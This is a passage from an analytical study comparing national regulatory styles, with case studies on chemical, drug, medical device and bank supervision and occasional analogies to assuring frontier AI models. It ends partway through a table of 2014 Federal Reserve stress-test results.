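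Jasanoff calls Germany's special law on genetic engineering programmatic legislation because it covered every aspect of the technology. Germany adopted it partly for constitutional reasons. Germans expect the state to guarantee adequate protection against industrial hazards, and the uncertain risks of genetic research seemed to undercut that guarantee. Jasanoff also attributes Germans' unusual hostility to the technology in the 1980s to memories of state-sponsored science under the Nazis. Countries on either side of the Atlantic later differed over releasing modified organisms into the environment, patenting engineered animals and accepting modified food.

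In this case, different framings led to different methods and different outcomes. A government could choose among the same three approaches to AI: assess each application, assess the training of powerful models whatever their use, or write one law for the whole technology. But the United States changed its mind while its institutions stayed much the same, which makes it hard to predict a country's choice from its culture.

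### One company, several regulators

Whole countries are hard to compare because their industries differ as well as their regulators. Kagan and Axelrad tried to avoid this problem by comparing the same company's experience in different countries. Their team first interviewed more than a hundred corporate executives and lawyers and over forty other specialists. Nine companies then agreed to detailed studies of their dealings with regulators or courts. A tenth study, on new chemicals, drew on interviews with officials at several multinationals. Where they could, the researchers checked what they heard against permits, applications and letters from regulators.

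Three of the environmental studies compare the United States with Europe:

| Activity | United States | Europe | Difference in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the clean-up of contaminated factory sites | 15 years at one site and 11 at another | Britain: just over 1 year; Netherlands: just over 5 years | None that the company could see; American clean-up began later |
| Getting permission for a landfill | California: 11 years and $15 million in legal costs; Pennsylvania: about 5 years and $1.45 million | England: 8 years and about $137,000; Netherlands: about 5 years and under $50,000 | Thicker, double liners at the American sites |
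| Changing paint shops at Ford factories | Over 4 years in both Minnesota and New Jersey | Germany: 5 months and 17 months | Slightly tighter American controls |

Much of the American delay came from having to prove compliance. The chemical company with the contaminated sites said its documents for American regulators typically filled a four-drawer cabinet, compared with about a foot of one drawer elsewhere. It estimated that the extra studies and negotiations added $8 million to $10 million to the cost of planning the two American clean-ups. When Axelrad interviewed its staff, work was well under way in Britain and the Netherlands, but the company was still waiting to hear whether American officials considered its analysis sufficient.

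Ford's permits show the same distrust. New Jersey set hourly, daily and annual emission limits for each step of the painting process and required continuous monitoring and quarterly reports. The German permit essentially set one annual limit and, after initial tests, required new performance tests only every three years. American officials demanded both more measurement and more record-keeping, so adversarial legalism may increase technical and process checks without favouring either.

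Kagan concludes that the American style often brought no extra protection to make up for its expense, though he is more tentative about this than about the costs. His own cases include exceptions. Opponents of the Minnesota paint shop used legal challenges to force a discussion that seems to have produced the shop's odour-control plan. The Californian landfill company agreed to about $10 million in payments and amenities for the community, compared with roughly $3 million in Pennsylvania and just under $2 million in Britain, though much of the money went to things unconnected with the waste. Litigation did not produce the liners at the American landfills, which federal standards already required.

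### The new-chemicals exception

For their study of chemical regulation, Lori Johnson, Tatsuya Fujie and Marius Aalders interviewed officials at a dozen multinationals about laws from the 1970s to 1990s that required companies to notify regulators of new substances. The European rules required a fixed set of toxicity tests for any new chemical sold at a ton or more a year, and additional tests as the tonnage rose. Japan required tests in stages, starting with a test of whether the substance breaks down in water.

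In the United States, a company giving notice of a new chemical had to submit only the data it already possessed. EPA scientists compared the chemical's structure with those of chemicals known to be hazardous and had ninety days to decide whether to ask for more data. They cleared almost 90 per cent of notices without restriction.

One company estimated that notifying regulators of a single new chemical cost $200,000 in Europe, $140,000 in Japan and $23,000 in the United States. For a family of forty-eight related chemicals, its estimates were almost $8 million, $680,000 and $102,000. Another company generally allowed two years to bring a chemical to market in Japan, one year in Europe and three to six months in the United States. Company officials from all three regions described the American system as the most flexible.

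American enforcement remained legalistic. The EPA could fine a company $25,000 for every day it sold a chemical without notice, and it once proposed a $22 million penalty, which negotiation reduced to $375,000. European and Japanese officials preferred warnings. But when European inspectors checked nearly 4,000 substances at ninety-six companies, they found that 37 per cent were new chemicals that nobody had reported to regulators, so even demanding tests provided little assurance about them.

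It is unclear whether the American approach protected people less well. In 1993 the EPA and the European authorities compared predictions based on chemical structure with test data for 144 chemicals. The predictions did very well on whether a substance would biodegrade (93 per cent) but poorly on vapour pressure (63 per cent) and boiling point (50 per cent). EPA officials considered the method good for deciding which chemicals needed testing but less good for predicting exactly how toxic they were. In 1994 Congress's audit office criticised the law for making unreasonable risk so hard to prove that the EPA had issued comprehensive controls on only nine chemicals in eighteen years. Johnson and her co-authors found no sign that the lighter testing had significantly increased the danger to the public, but had no good way of measuring it.

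This case is a serious problem for the claim that Americans prefer formal tests and Europeans prefer judgment. Here the Americans relied on expert judgment, and the Europeans relied on standard tests triggered by tonnage. The study offers a political explanation, but only as speculation. Congress wrote the law when critics were attacking slow drug approvals, and it wanted to avoid similar delays. The European Community wanted uniform rules across its member states, so it left national officials little discretion. The American programme was also run by a single, expert federal office. The same was true of the licensing of biological drugs, another area in which Kagan saw less adversarial legalism.

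### Did Europe and America change places?

Vogel did much to popularise the idea of national regulatory styles, but in his later book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) he finds that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter and more innovative than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe then took the lead. This reversal suggests that national cultures do not fix attitudes to risk.

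Vogel's earlier examples include car exhausts and aerosol sprays. The United States passed the law that led to catalytic converters in new cars in 1970, and the European Community followed in 1989. American regulators banned ozone-destroying chemicals from most sprays in the 1970s, while the Community settled for a 30 per cent cut. By the 1990s Europe was restricting genetically modified food and hormones in beef, over American objections. He attributes the change to shifts in public opinion, in the preferences of political leaders and in the criteria governments used to evaluate policy.

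The main challenge to this account is *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Fabry and Garbasso (2014) describe as a book by twenty-seven European and American experts. Its editors suspected that earlier researchers had generalised from famous disputes. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) had already set out the quantitative part of the analysis. For that paper, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues collected lists of risks from 228 sources, mostly academic, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random.

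For each of 100 risks, and for every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules. They recorded +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie or insufficient information, and weighted each score by their confidence in it. The average over all risks and years was close to zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards Europe by 0.06 on the weighted scores and 0.12 on the unweighted ones. These shifts are equivalent to 3 and 6 of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The change since 1989 was not statistically significant on the weighted scores and only marginally so on the unweighted ones. Ecological risks moved the most, by 0.19.

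The averages conceal much variation. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, although the researchers found no information on 12 of these. On another 20, the difference was constant, with Europe stricter on 11 and the United States on 9. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, while the remaining 12 followed more complicated paths. Only five risks showed the full reversal that Vogel describes.

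Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) defend these results in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. They list risks on which the United States became more cautious than Europe, including mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco and terrorism. They also doubt one of Vogel's causes. American presidents were already requiring economic analysis of new regulations at least a decade before 1990, and the European Union adopted a similar requirement from 2001, so the timing does not fit a European turn to precaution around 1990. In their view, particular crises and institutions explain more than any general change in national approach, and governments often borrow from each other.

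Hammitt and colleagues improved on Vogel's approach by sampling risks at random, but they addressed a different question. They gave every risk equal weight, so a minor occupational hazard counted as much as climate change. They scored laws as written, ignoring enforcement, and counted missing information as a tie, which pulled the results towards no difference. Their sample is good evidence about regulation in general, but Vogel's cases may be a better guide to highly publicised hazards, which probably include frontier AI.

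Both sides agree that fixed cultures of risk do not determine how strict a country's rules are, but a country's way of regulating could still outlast changes in strictness. *The Good Government* (Lahusen, 2000) reports on a project that included more than 140 interviews about clean-air policy in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Each country had a recognisable style: pragmatic compromise in Britain, a strong central administration in France, consensus among professionals in Germany and adversarial competition in the United States. All four were becoming more cooperative, though. A country can therefore tighten or relax its standards without changing whom it consults or how it settles arguments, and a study of strictness alone would miss that continuity.

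### What a few cases can show

A case study can follow a chain of events that a dataset reduces to a score. In the landfill research, for example, opponents sued, and the company lost years before agreeing to pay for parks and tree planting to end the dispute. One well-documented case can also refute a sweeping claim, as the new-chemicals study refutes the claim that American regulation is always slower and more expensive.

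Such cases cannot show how common a pattern is. Kagan calls his selection of companies "opportunistic" because the researchers found most of them through personal contacts. Officials at the company with the contaminated sites suggested that subject because they had found the American rules on it especially adversarial, so the study probably overstates the typical difference. But in three of the ten studies, company officials were in many respects less critical of the American system than of its foreign counterpart.

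Comparing only a few countries also leaves too many possible causes for their differences. *Environmental Enforcement*, a comparison of Britain and the United States, attributes their different systems to cultural, social and historical factors, which rules out very little. Comparisons within one country can help narrow the causes. The landfill company's legal costs were about ten times as high in California as in Pennsylvania, under the same federal law and presumably much the same national culture. The organisation of government seems to explain the gap, since one environmental agency coordinated the permits in Pennsylvania, while the company needed approvals or agreements from sixteen bodies in California.

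A less obvious problem with the matched design is that one country's rules can affect what a company does in another. When the chemical company discovered contamination in Britain, it used the investigation procedures it had developed for the United States, although no British regulation required them. Large chemical manufacturers often ran the European tests and sent the results to the EPA as well. A researcher who finds equal protection in two countries might conclude that the stricter regulator achieved nothing, even though its demands had raised standards in both. Comparisons of AI developers will face the same difficulty whenever a company runs one set of safety tests for every market.

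## Case studies from the regulation of drugs and medical devices

Drug companies often submit the same clinical trials to American and European regulators, so drug licensing shows what happens when officials check much the same evidence in different ways. Medical devices are a harder test of process assurance because Europe leaves much of the checking to private certifiers.

### How a drug gets its licence

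A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, usually in three phases. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly check safety. Phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works, with more patients and tighter controls. The company then applies for a licence, submitting its results and a description of how it makes the drug. Martine Kraus, in a chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters*, reports that applications in the 1990s often ran to between 50,000 and 250,000 pages.

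The animal studies, trials and statistics are technical evidence about the drug itself, while the process evidence concerns how people made and tested it. "Good manufacturing practice" includes hygiene, equipment and record-keeping in factories. "Good clinical practice" covers the conduct of trials, including patients' consent and the honest recording of results. Inspectors visit factories and clinics to check both.

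A statistician can find a mistake in the analysis of a trial but may not notice that a clinic invented some of its patients. An inspector who compares the trial data with the clinic's own files is more likely to notice. Similarly, a successful trial is evidence about the batches tested, but the factory could still make next year's batches badly.

The balance depends partly on the product. Biologics, which are made from or with living organisms, are less stable than ordinary drugs, easier to contaminate and harder to analyse, so American regulators control their manufacture more strictly. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory that governments have more reason to regulate a company's management when results are hard to measure.

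### What thalidomide changed

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961, it had injured some 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. No West German agency had to examine a drug before it went on sale. Even the country's first national medicines act, passed in 1961, only required companies to register their products.

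Schmucker (2008), in *The Impact of European Integration on the German System*, attributes this weak oversight mainly to a corporatist political culture in which industry had high standing and was long able to prevent the state from intervening directly. He draws on Arthur Daemmrich, whose *Pharmacopolitics* (2004) compares drug regulation in the United States and Germany. Daemmrich uses the term "therapeutic culture" for the relations between the state, drug companies, doctors and patients. In his account, the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to act as the patient's protector and trusted standardised trials with statistical analysis. German institutions left more to the judgment of experienced doctors and to negotiation between the medical profession, industry and the state.

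Before 1962, American law already made companies wait for the FDA before selling a new drug. Frances Kelsey, the officer reviewing thalidomide, kept it off the market, but the company could still distribute it for research during the review. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and seventeen later reported having deformed infants. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and tightened control over human trials.

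Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's authority rests on its reputation with the public, Congress, doctors and companies. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide the most vivid event in building that reputation. The reputation gave the agency the power to keep drugs off the market and also what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to shape the methods and vocabulary that others use to develop and judge drugs.

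The FDA's reputation may be partly due to luck. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the injuries came to light. The agency was still reviewing the drug and might well have approved it. The institute also quotes two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

In *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, former FDA official Henry Miller attributes the agency's caution to its officials' career incentives. An official who approves a harmful drug faces congressional investigations and may lose their career, while one who delays a useful drug rarely attracts attention. This is plausible, but regulators in most countries face some version of the same incentives, so it does not explain why the Americans and Germans chose different evidence.

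Carpenter's account also fits poorly with Porter's theory that officials adopt rigid numerical methods because outsiders distrust them, because the FDA enforced demanding statistical standards while its reputation was high. Porter could reply that the agency adopted those standards when Congress and the press were watching it most closely.

West Germany introduced licensing much later, in a 1976 law that took effect in 1978. The *History* published by BfArM, the German drug regulator, treats the thalidomide disaster as the turning point. Schmucker also points to weak regulation at home, which had begun to obstruct German exports, and to a 1965 European directive that required member states to license drugs before sale. The delay suggests that thalidomide alone did not change the German system. The older corporatist culture slowed the change that European law required but could not prevent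 it.

### Raw data or the company's summary

The FDA's statisticians routinely work with patient-level data, the individual records behind a trial's published averages. They can recalculate the main result and check whether it holds under different assumptions.

Suppose a company assigns 200 patients to a drug and 200 to a placebo. It reports that 108 of the 180 who finished the drug recovered (60 per cent), compared with 95 of the 190 who finished the placebo (50 per cent). If a statistician counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates fall to 54 and 47.5 per cent, and the drug's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5. A summary that listed the dropouts would be enough for this calculation. The individual records might also show that most of those who stopped taking the drug did so just after a bad reaction.

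European assessors relied more on the company's own analysis than the FDA's biologics centre did. Kraus found that in the early 1990s they required "Expert Reports", in which a qualified specialist summarised and assessed each main part of the application. The assessors turned to detailed statistics only when a report seemed inconsistent or weak. The FDA centre's statistical division systematically reviewed the data, and the centre tested many batches in its own laboratories. In AI assurance, the nearest equivalent is the difference between reading the developer's documentation of its tests and running the model.

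Schmucker traces the German requirement for an expert report to European legislation, which the 1976 law put into effect, so the report did not grow out of German custom alone. A researcher who looked only at German practice in the 1990s could easily mistake this fairly recent legal duty for an old national custom.

The contrast has weakened, but it still holds. The FDA has required standardised electronic data for trials that began after December 2016. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the whole European Union, can request patient-level data but does not routinely receive them in an easily analysed form. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies submit summaries or PDF listings of individual patients' data, which can slow assessment.

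In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer structured data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants surveyed, 83 per cent saw some added value for the assessment of drugs, such as deeper analysis than the summaries allowed or fewer questions to the company. Participants saw the most value for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks. The data could also help inspectors choose which trial sites to visit, so technical analysis could make process checks more effective.

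These are the opinions of participants in a small voluntary pilot, which did not measure whether re-analysis led to better decisions. Psarelli (2024), in *Clinical study data pilot*, counts nine applications by November 2024, and EMA has since extended the pilot until further notice. The European Commission has also proposed a reform under which companies would systematically submit such data with a first application.

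State capacity explains part of the difference. The EMA reports that European regulators had uneven experience of analysing trial data and needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. But agencies that had long relied on expert reports had less reason to hire them, so the shortage may itself result from the European method.

### One clotting factor, two regulators

Kraus compared how a multinational she calls Company Y obtained American and European licences for a genetically engineered clotting factor for haemophilia. She interviewed the officials responsible, read the applications and the regulators' replies, and checked her findings with officials at other companies.

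The FDA concentrated on the factory and its equipment. Nine of the fourteen pages in its draft application form for such products covered manufacturing, and only one covered the animal and clinical studies, along with labelling, samples and several other matters. European officials wanted to know why Company Y had designed its process as it had, which variables mattered most and what would happen outside the chosen limits. When the company said that it could remove 80 to 90 per cent of a contaminant, the FDA accepted the range, but the Europeans required proof that the company had operated at both 80 and 90 per cent.

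The FDA examined the trial data more systematically but accepted looser evidence about the manufacturing process. European assessors relied more on written analysis but demanded extra tests to support that analysis. This makes it hard to describe one side as trusting measurements and the other as trusting documents.

The two sides also disagreed about traces of material from the cells used to make the drug. Company Y first proposed a limit of 500 picograms per unit to the FDA, which thought this high, so the company lowered it to 100. After reviewing all the data, the FDA concluded that the company operated well within that limit and suggested tightening it. The company proposed 50, which the FDA accepted, and generally operated at 30. European officials insisted on 10, saying that this was the American standard, but the FDA had held companies to that figure only briefly in 1991 before abandoning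 it. The strict limit caused some batches to fail, costing up to $10 million each, but the search for the cause led the company to improve its purification system.

The FDA took 31 months to approve the product, not counting a ten-month pause for a contamination problem at the factory. European approval took 20 months counting only the successful application, 25 months including an earlier application that the German authorities returned as incomplete, and 37 months including the year the company spent redesigning it. Those figures include approval by most member states, but Italy took almost a year and a half after the European committee's recommendation, and Belgium had still not decided by March 1996.

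Inspections also departed from the usual stereotypes. Company officials described a British visit to their American factory as "very harsh", while FDA inspections were frequent but often cursory. The officials thought the British inspectors were better trained and had more prestigious jobs. Because of high staff turnover at the FDA, new reviewers knew little about the company and tended to follow the rules more rigidly. In this case, training and turnover seem to explain more than national culture does.

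Kraus also describes a safety rule that may have made products more dangerous. In 1992 the FDA told manufacturers who pooled donated plasma to exclude any plasma containing hepatitis C antibodies. Some companies objected that removing the antibodies could increase the risk of infection. One company that followed the rule later learned that its product had infected hundreds of patients, and tests traced the infections to the antibody-free batches. The FDA replied that the company should have added another step to remove viruses.

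This was Company Y's first genetically engineered product under a new European procedure, so later applicants probably had an easier time. By 1999 the FDA and the European authorities had both cut their review times to less than a year. The FDA was moving towards the European analysis of manufacturing processes, while the European authorities were inspecting more American factories.

### How often the agencies agree

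Officials from EMA and the FDA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. According to Grégoire Paquet's summary of the study, the agencies agreed on 91 per cent of applications at the first decision, and on 98 per cent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for another review. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that in most of the early disagreements EMA approved a drug and the FDA at first did not. At the end, the agencies still disagreed on only two drugs, both of which EMA had approved.

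Regulators can approve the same drug but analyze the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA approved through faster procedures before other agencies approved them. In 19 of 28 European decisions, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

The two agencies can also approve the same drug at different times. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* finds that the EMA was on average only about a month later than the FDA for drugs both approved between 2013 and 2023. This estimate is rough because it uses calendar years. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports a median delay of about twelve months in Europe for these drugs.

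In a small American experiment, different assessors also agreed. From 1992 to 1994 the FDA paid Mitre, a nonprofit consultancy, to review five applications to supplement existing drug licences. Miller reports that Mitre reached the same conclusion as the agency every time, and that each review took two to four months and cost $20,000 to $70,000. Five cases are too few to show that an outside reviewer would catch a rare but serious problem.

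The high agreement suggests that re-analysing raw data seldom changes the final decision when both agencies have good trials to assess. That does not make re-analysis unnecessary, because agreement rates are weak evidence of what would happen if neither agency checked the raw data. A company that expects American statisticians to recalculate its results has a reason to get them right, and European assessors then receive a more reliable summary. Both agencies can also reach the same wrong decision, especially if they relied on the same misleading trial.

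As with chemicals, different methods often led to similar decisions, but that does not make the methods interchangeable when companies choose their own tests or the science is immature.

### Thirty years of harmonisation

Part of the agreement comes from a long effort to make companies submit similar evidence everywhere. The European directive of 1965 made quality, safety and efficacy the criteria for a licence, and directives in 1975 specified the tests required. Persuading governments to accept each other's conclusions took much longer. Under a procedure introduced in 1975, a company with a licence in one country could ask others to recognise it. Schmucker reports that in nearly every case the other countries withheld approval.

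A second procedure, introduced in 1987 for high-technology medicines, had a European committee recommend a decision, but national agencies could ignore its recommendation. Many drug companies also preferred national agencies they already knew. Legislation adopted in 1993 created the European agency, and from 1995 a company could obtain one licence valid in every member state. Europe thus took about thirty years to get from common criteria to a common decision.

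Regulators and companies from Europe, the United States and Japan founded the International Conference on Harmonisation in 1990. They agreed on common rules for clinical trials and, in 2000, on a common format for applications. The format combines full study reports with written overviews, which replaced the European expert reports. The FDA also requires the datasets. A company can therefore prepare most of an application once, but each agency still decides how deeply to examine it.

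Mutual recognition of inspections took longer. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to work towards relying on each other's factory inspections, but the FDA did not recognise the inspectorates of every member state for human medicines until 2019. This was harder than agreeing on a form because each side had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were competent.

IRGC's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017) concludes that American and European drug licensing have been converging and finds no apparent difference in the two populations' attitudes to risk. This counts against the idea that each side's methods reflect a difference in how much risk its public will accept.

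### The PIP breast implants

Europe has a central licensing system for drugs, but manufacturers of riskier medical devices instead hire a notified body, the kind of independent certifier that the EU later adopted for some high-risk AI systems. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality-management system and the design file for its implants. The file described an approved medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the certifier's visits. The Court of Justice of the European Union later recorded that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

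French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

The case shows how a process review can fail when the assessor accepts the company's description of its process. Chemical tests on implants from hospital stocks could have revealed the wrong gel. A more skeptical check of the accounts could have revealed it too, because PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Shallow process assurance therefore contributed to the failure as much as the lack of technical tests did.

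The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter listing serious manufacturing failures. This suggests that the American system was better, but does not settle the question. The saline implants did not contain the fraudulent gel, so nobody can say whether the FDA would have found it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman whose PIP implants had been removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The German Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed with each other for years before the Paris appeal court held in 2021 that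 TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

By then the EU had changed the rules. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires at least one every five years. Certifiers must also test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the manufacturer's purchases of essential materials match the number of finished products. The manufacturer still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

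## Case studies from financial supervision

A bank supervisor can check a bank's figures, such as the capital it holds against losses, or examine how its managers identify and control risk. This is similar to the choice between testing an AI model and reviewing its developer. Financial supervisors have combined the two supervisory approaches in several ways, and their failures are unusually well documented.

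### Principles and Northern Rock

Principles-based regulation sets broad duties and leaves firms to work out how to fulfil them. The best-known regulator to use this approach was Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013. For example, the FSA required firms to act with integrity and with due care and diligence.

*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) distinguishes the form of a rulebook from how officials apply it. The FSA's principles came with several thousand pages of detailed rules, so the British system was distinctive mainly in how officials applied them. In Black's model of that practice, officials and firms keep discussing what each principle is for, enforcement depends on the firm's attitude, and the regulator deliberately relies on the firm's management and controls, which is close to process assurance.

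Black also argues that principles cannot survive punitive enforcement, because a firm that expects a penalty for every misreading will demand precise rules. If so, a country with the adversarial legalism Kagan describes would struggle to keep a principles-based system even if it adopted one.

Northern Rock was an English mortgage bank that borrowed heavily from financial markets, while most of its rivals relied more on savers' deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that borrowing, and in September the Bank of England had to rescue it. Eighteen months earlier, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), a panel at its regulator, the FSA, had decided that the bank should get the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three.

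The FSA's internal auditors then investigated their own organisation. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held eight formal meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, of which five were on the same day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the same part of 2007. Until February 2007, the FSA assigned Northern Rock to departments or teams that dealt mainly with insurers, and it was the only "high impact" firm without a programme for reducing its risks.

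The FSA neglected Northern Rock's finances as well as its management. The auditors found that supervisors did not have to give the FSA's risk panels any developed financial analysis. A simple comparison of the bank's funding with that of other mortgage lenders would have shown how unusual the bank was.

The FSA blamed the way its staff had applied the system. In a statement published in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation and doubted that better supervision would have saved Northern Rock. The auditors called the bank an extreme case that did not reflect how the FSA generally supervised important firms.

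Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, went further and told a parliamentary committee that the FSA's regulatory philosophy had been wrong in retrospect, as the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009) records. The FSA had not seen questioning a bank's strategy as its job, and politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive. Accountancy Age's *Lord Turner* (2009) adds that he accepted the criticism that supervisors had focused on banks' processes and missed the greater risk in the banks' lending.

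Turner's diagnosis is more persuasive for the whole banking system than for Northern Rock, where supervisors barely examined the processes either. He also had less reason than the 2008 board to defend the old approach. According to InsureReinsure's summary, his proposed reforms moved the FSA's attention from internal processes and structures to business strategies and risks across the system.

### Why the American failures matter

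American banking supervision relied more on detailed rules than British supervision did, and it failed too. The FSA's *Turner Review* (2009) groups Northern Rock with two American lenders, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, as "narrow" banks, which took deposits and made loans without much risky trading. British supervisors had hardly examined Northern Rock. In 2011 a US Senate subcommittee reported that federal examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008 but had not forced the bank to correct them.

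The contrast between British principles and American rules is also too simple. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman Brothers and other large investment banks under a voluntary programme that let them calculate capital with their own models. The two countries' systems were also connected, because the FSA supervised Lehman's main British subsidiary but relied heavily on the American authorities to ensure that the whole group was sound.

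The crisis therefore did not fairly test one style against the other. Black thinks it damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation more because scholars and reformers had expected so much of that style, while few of them had expected detailed rules to work well.

### One portfolio, seventeen answers

Supervisors could have seen the risk in the numbers only if the numbers measured it reliably. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees minimum capital standards that its members write into their own rules. Since the 1990s, these standards have let banks use approved internal models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses.

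The usual measure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1 per cent of the time over a given period. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* describes the original formula, in which a bank's capital requirement was its average value at risk over the previous sixty trading days multiplied by a factor. The factor was generally three, but supervisors could raise it. After the crisis the Committee added "stressed" value at risk, which uses data from a period of market turmoil, and an incremental risk charge for defaults and credit downgrades.

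Two banks with different capital requirements may own different assets. To rule this out, the Basel Committee had fifteen banks model identical hypothetical portfolios in an initial exercise. According to its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), about a quarter of the variation for a diversified portfolio came from supervisors' multipliers, which neither banks nor supervisors usually disclosed. The same international standard could therefore produce different requirements depending on who supervised the bank.

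Seventeen banks from nine countries took part in a larger exercise later that year. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital requirement for the portfolio combining all the others ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The range did not change when the Committee set every multiplier to three, so this time supervisors contributed little to the variation. Most of it came from the banks' modelling choices, such as how many years of market data to use.

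The Committee then recalculated value at risk with the same data period, scaling method and percentile for every bank. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the inputs, which were the histories of daily profits and losses that each bank had calculated for the same portfolios.

The Committee did not try to judge which bank was right. It thought some diversity was healthy, because banks with identical models could all make the same mistake at once. It also warned that small sets of invented portfolios show potential variation, not the actual variation between banks. Even so, a threefold range makes it hard to argue that a regulator can judge a bank's safety from its capital figure.

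The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes a lending exercise in which 32 banks assessed many of the same borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers similarly but estimated different probabilities of default and different losses. For some outliers, these differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points.

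AI evaluators could easily face the same problem. Several teams might agree on which of two models is better at hacking but, because they use different prompts and tools, disagree on whether that model crosses a legal threshold. To enforce the threshold, a regulator would need a standard testing procedure, or at least a common set of models on which to compare the testers.

Repeated comparison seems to help. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, runs a similar exercise every year. It measures dispersion by dividing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles by their sum, so quartiles of 86 and 114 give 14 per cent. *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) reports an average dispersion of 14 per cent for value at risk among 43 banks. For currency portfolios, the figure had fallen from 41 per cent in 2017 to 11 per cent. But average dispersion was still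 27 per cent for stressed value at risk and 43 per cent for the incremental risk charge, a level at which the upper quartile is about two and a half times the lower one.

A formula set by regulators gives more consistent results. The EBA (2026) reports an average dispersion of only 8 per cent for the main part of the standardised method that banks can use instead of their own models. But a common formula may fit an unusual bank badly. The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* still allows banks flexibility in designing their models, subject to minimum standards.

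### Passing the numbers and failing the plan

After the crisis, the US Federal Reserve tried to combine the two kinds of check. Each year, large banks had to submit a capital plan that included their proposed dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve could reject the plan because of its numbers or because of how the bank had produced it.

In the quantitative part, officials estimated each bank's losses over nine quarters that included a hypothetical severe recession. The bank had to keep several capital ratios above their minimums. The best known, the tier 1 common ratio, is roughly shareholders' common equity divided by risk-weighted assets, and its minimum was 5 per cent. A bank with $80 billion of common equity and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8 per cent. If the recession and the planned payouts reduced its equity by $35 billion and its assets did not change,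 the ratio would fall to 4.5 per cent and the bank would fail the test.

The qualitative part covered the bank's ability to identify and measure its own risks, the assumptions behind its plan, and its governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve reasoned that a standard recession scenario could not capture every bank's particular risks, so each bank had to be able to identify its own.

The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) covers thirty banks. Officials refused five plans, four of them only on qualitative grounds:

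| Bank | Lowest tier 1 common ratio in the severe recession | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Refused because of its planning process |
| Santander | 7.9% | Refused because of its planning process |
| HSBC | 6.6% | Refused because of its planning process |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Refused because of its planning process |
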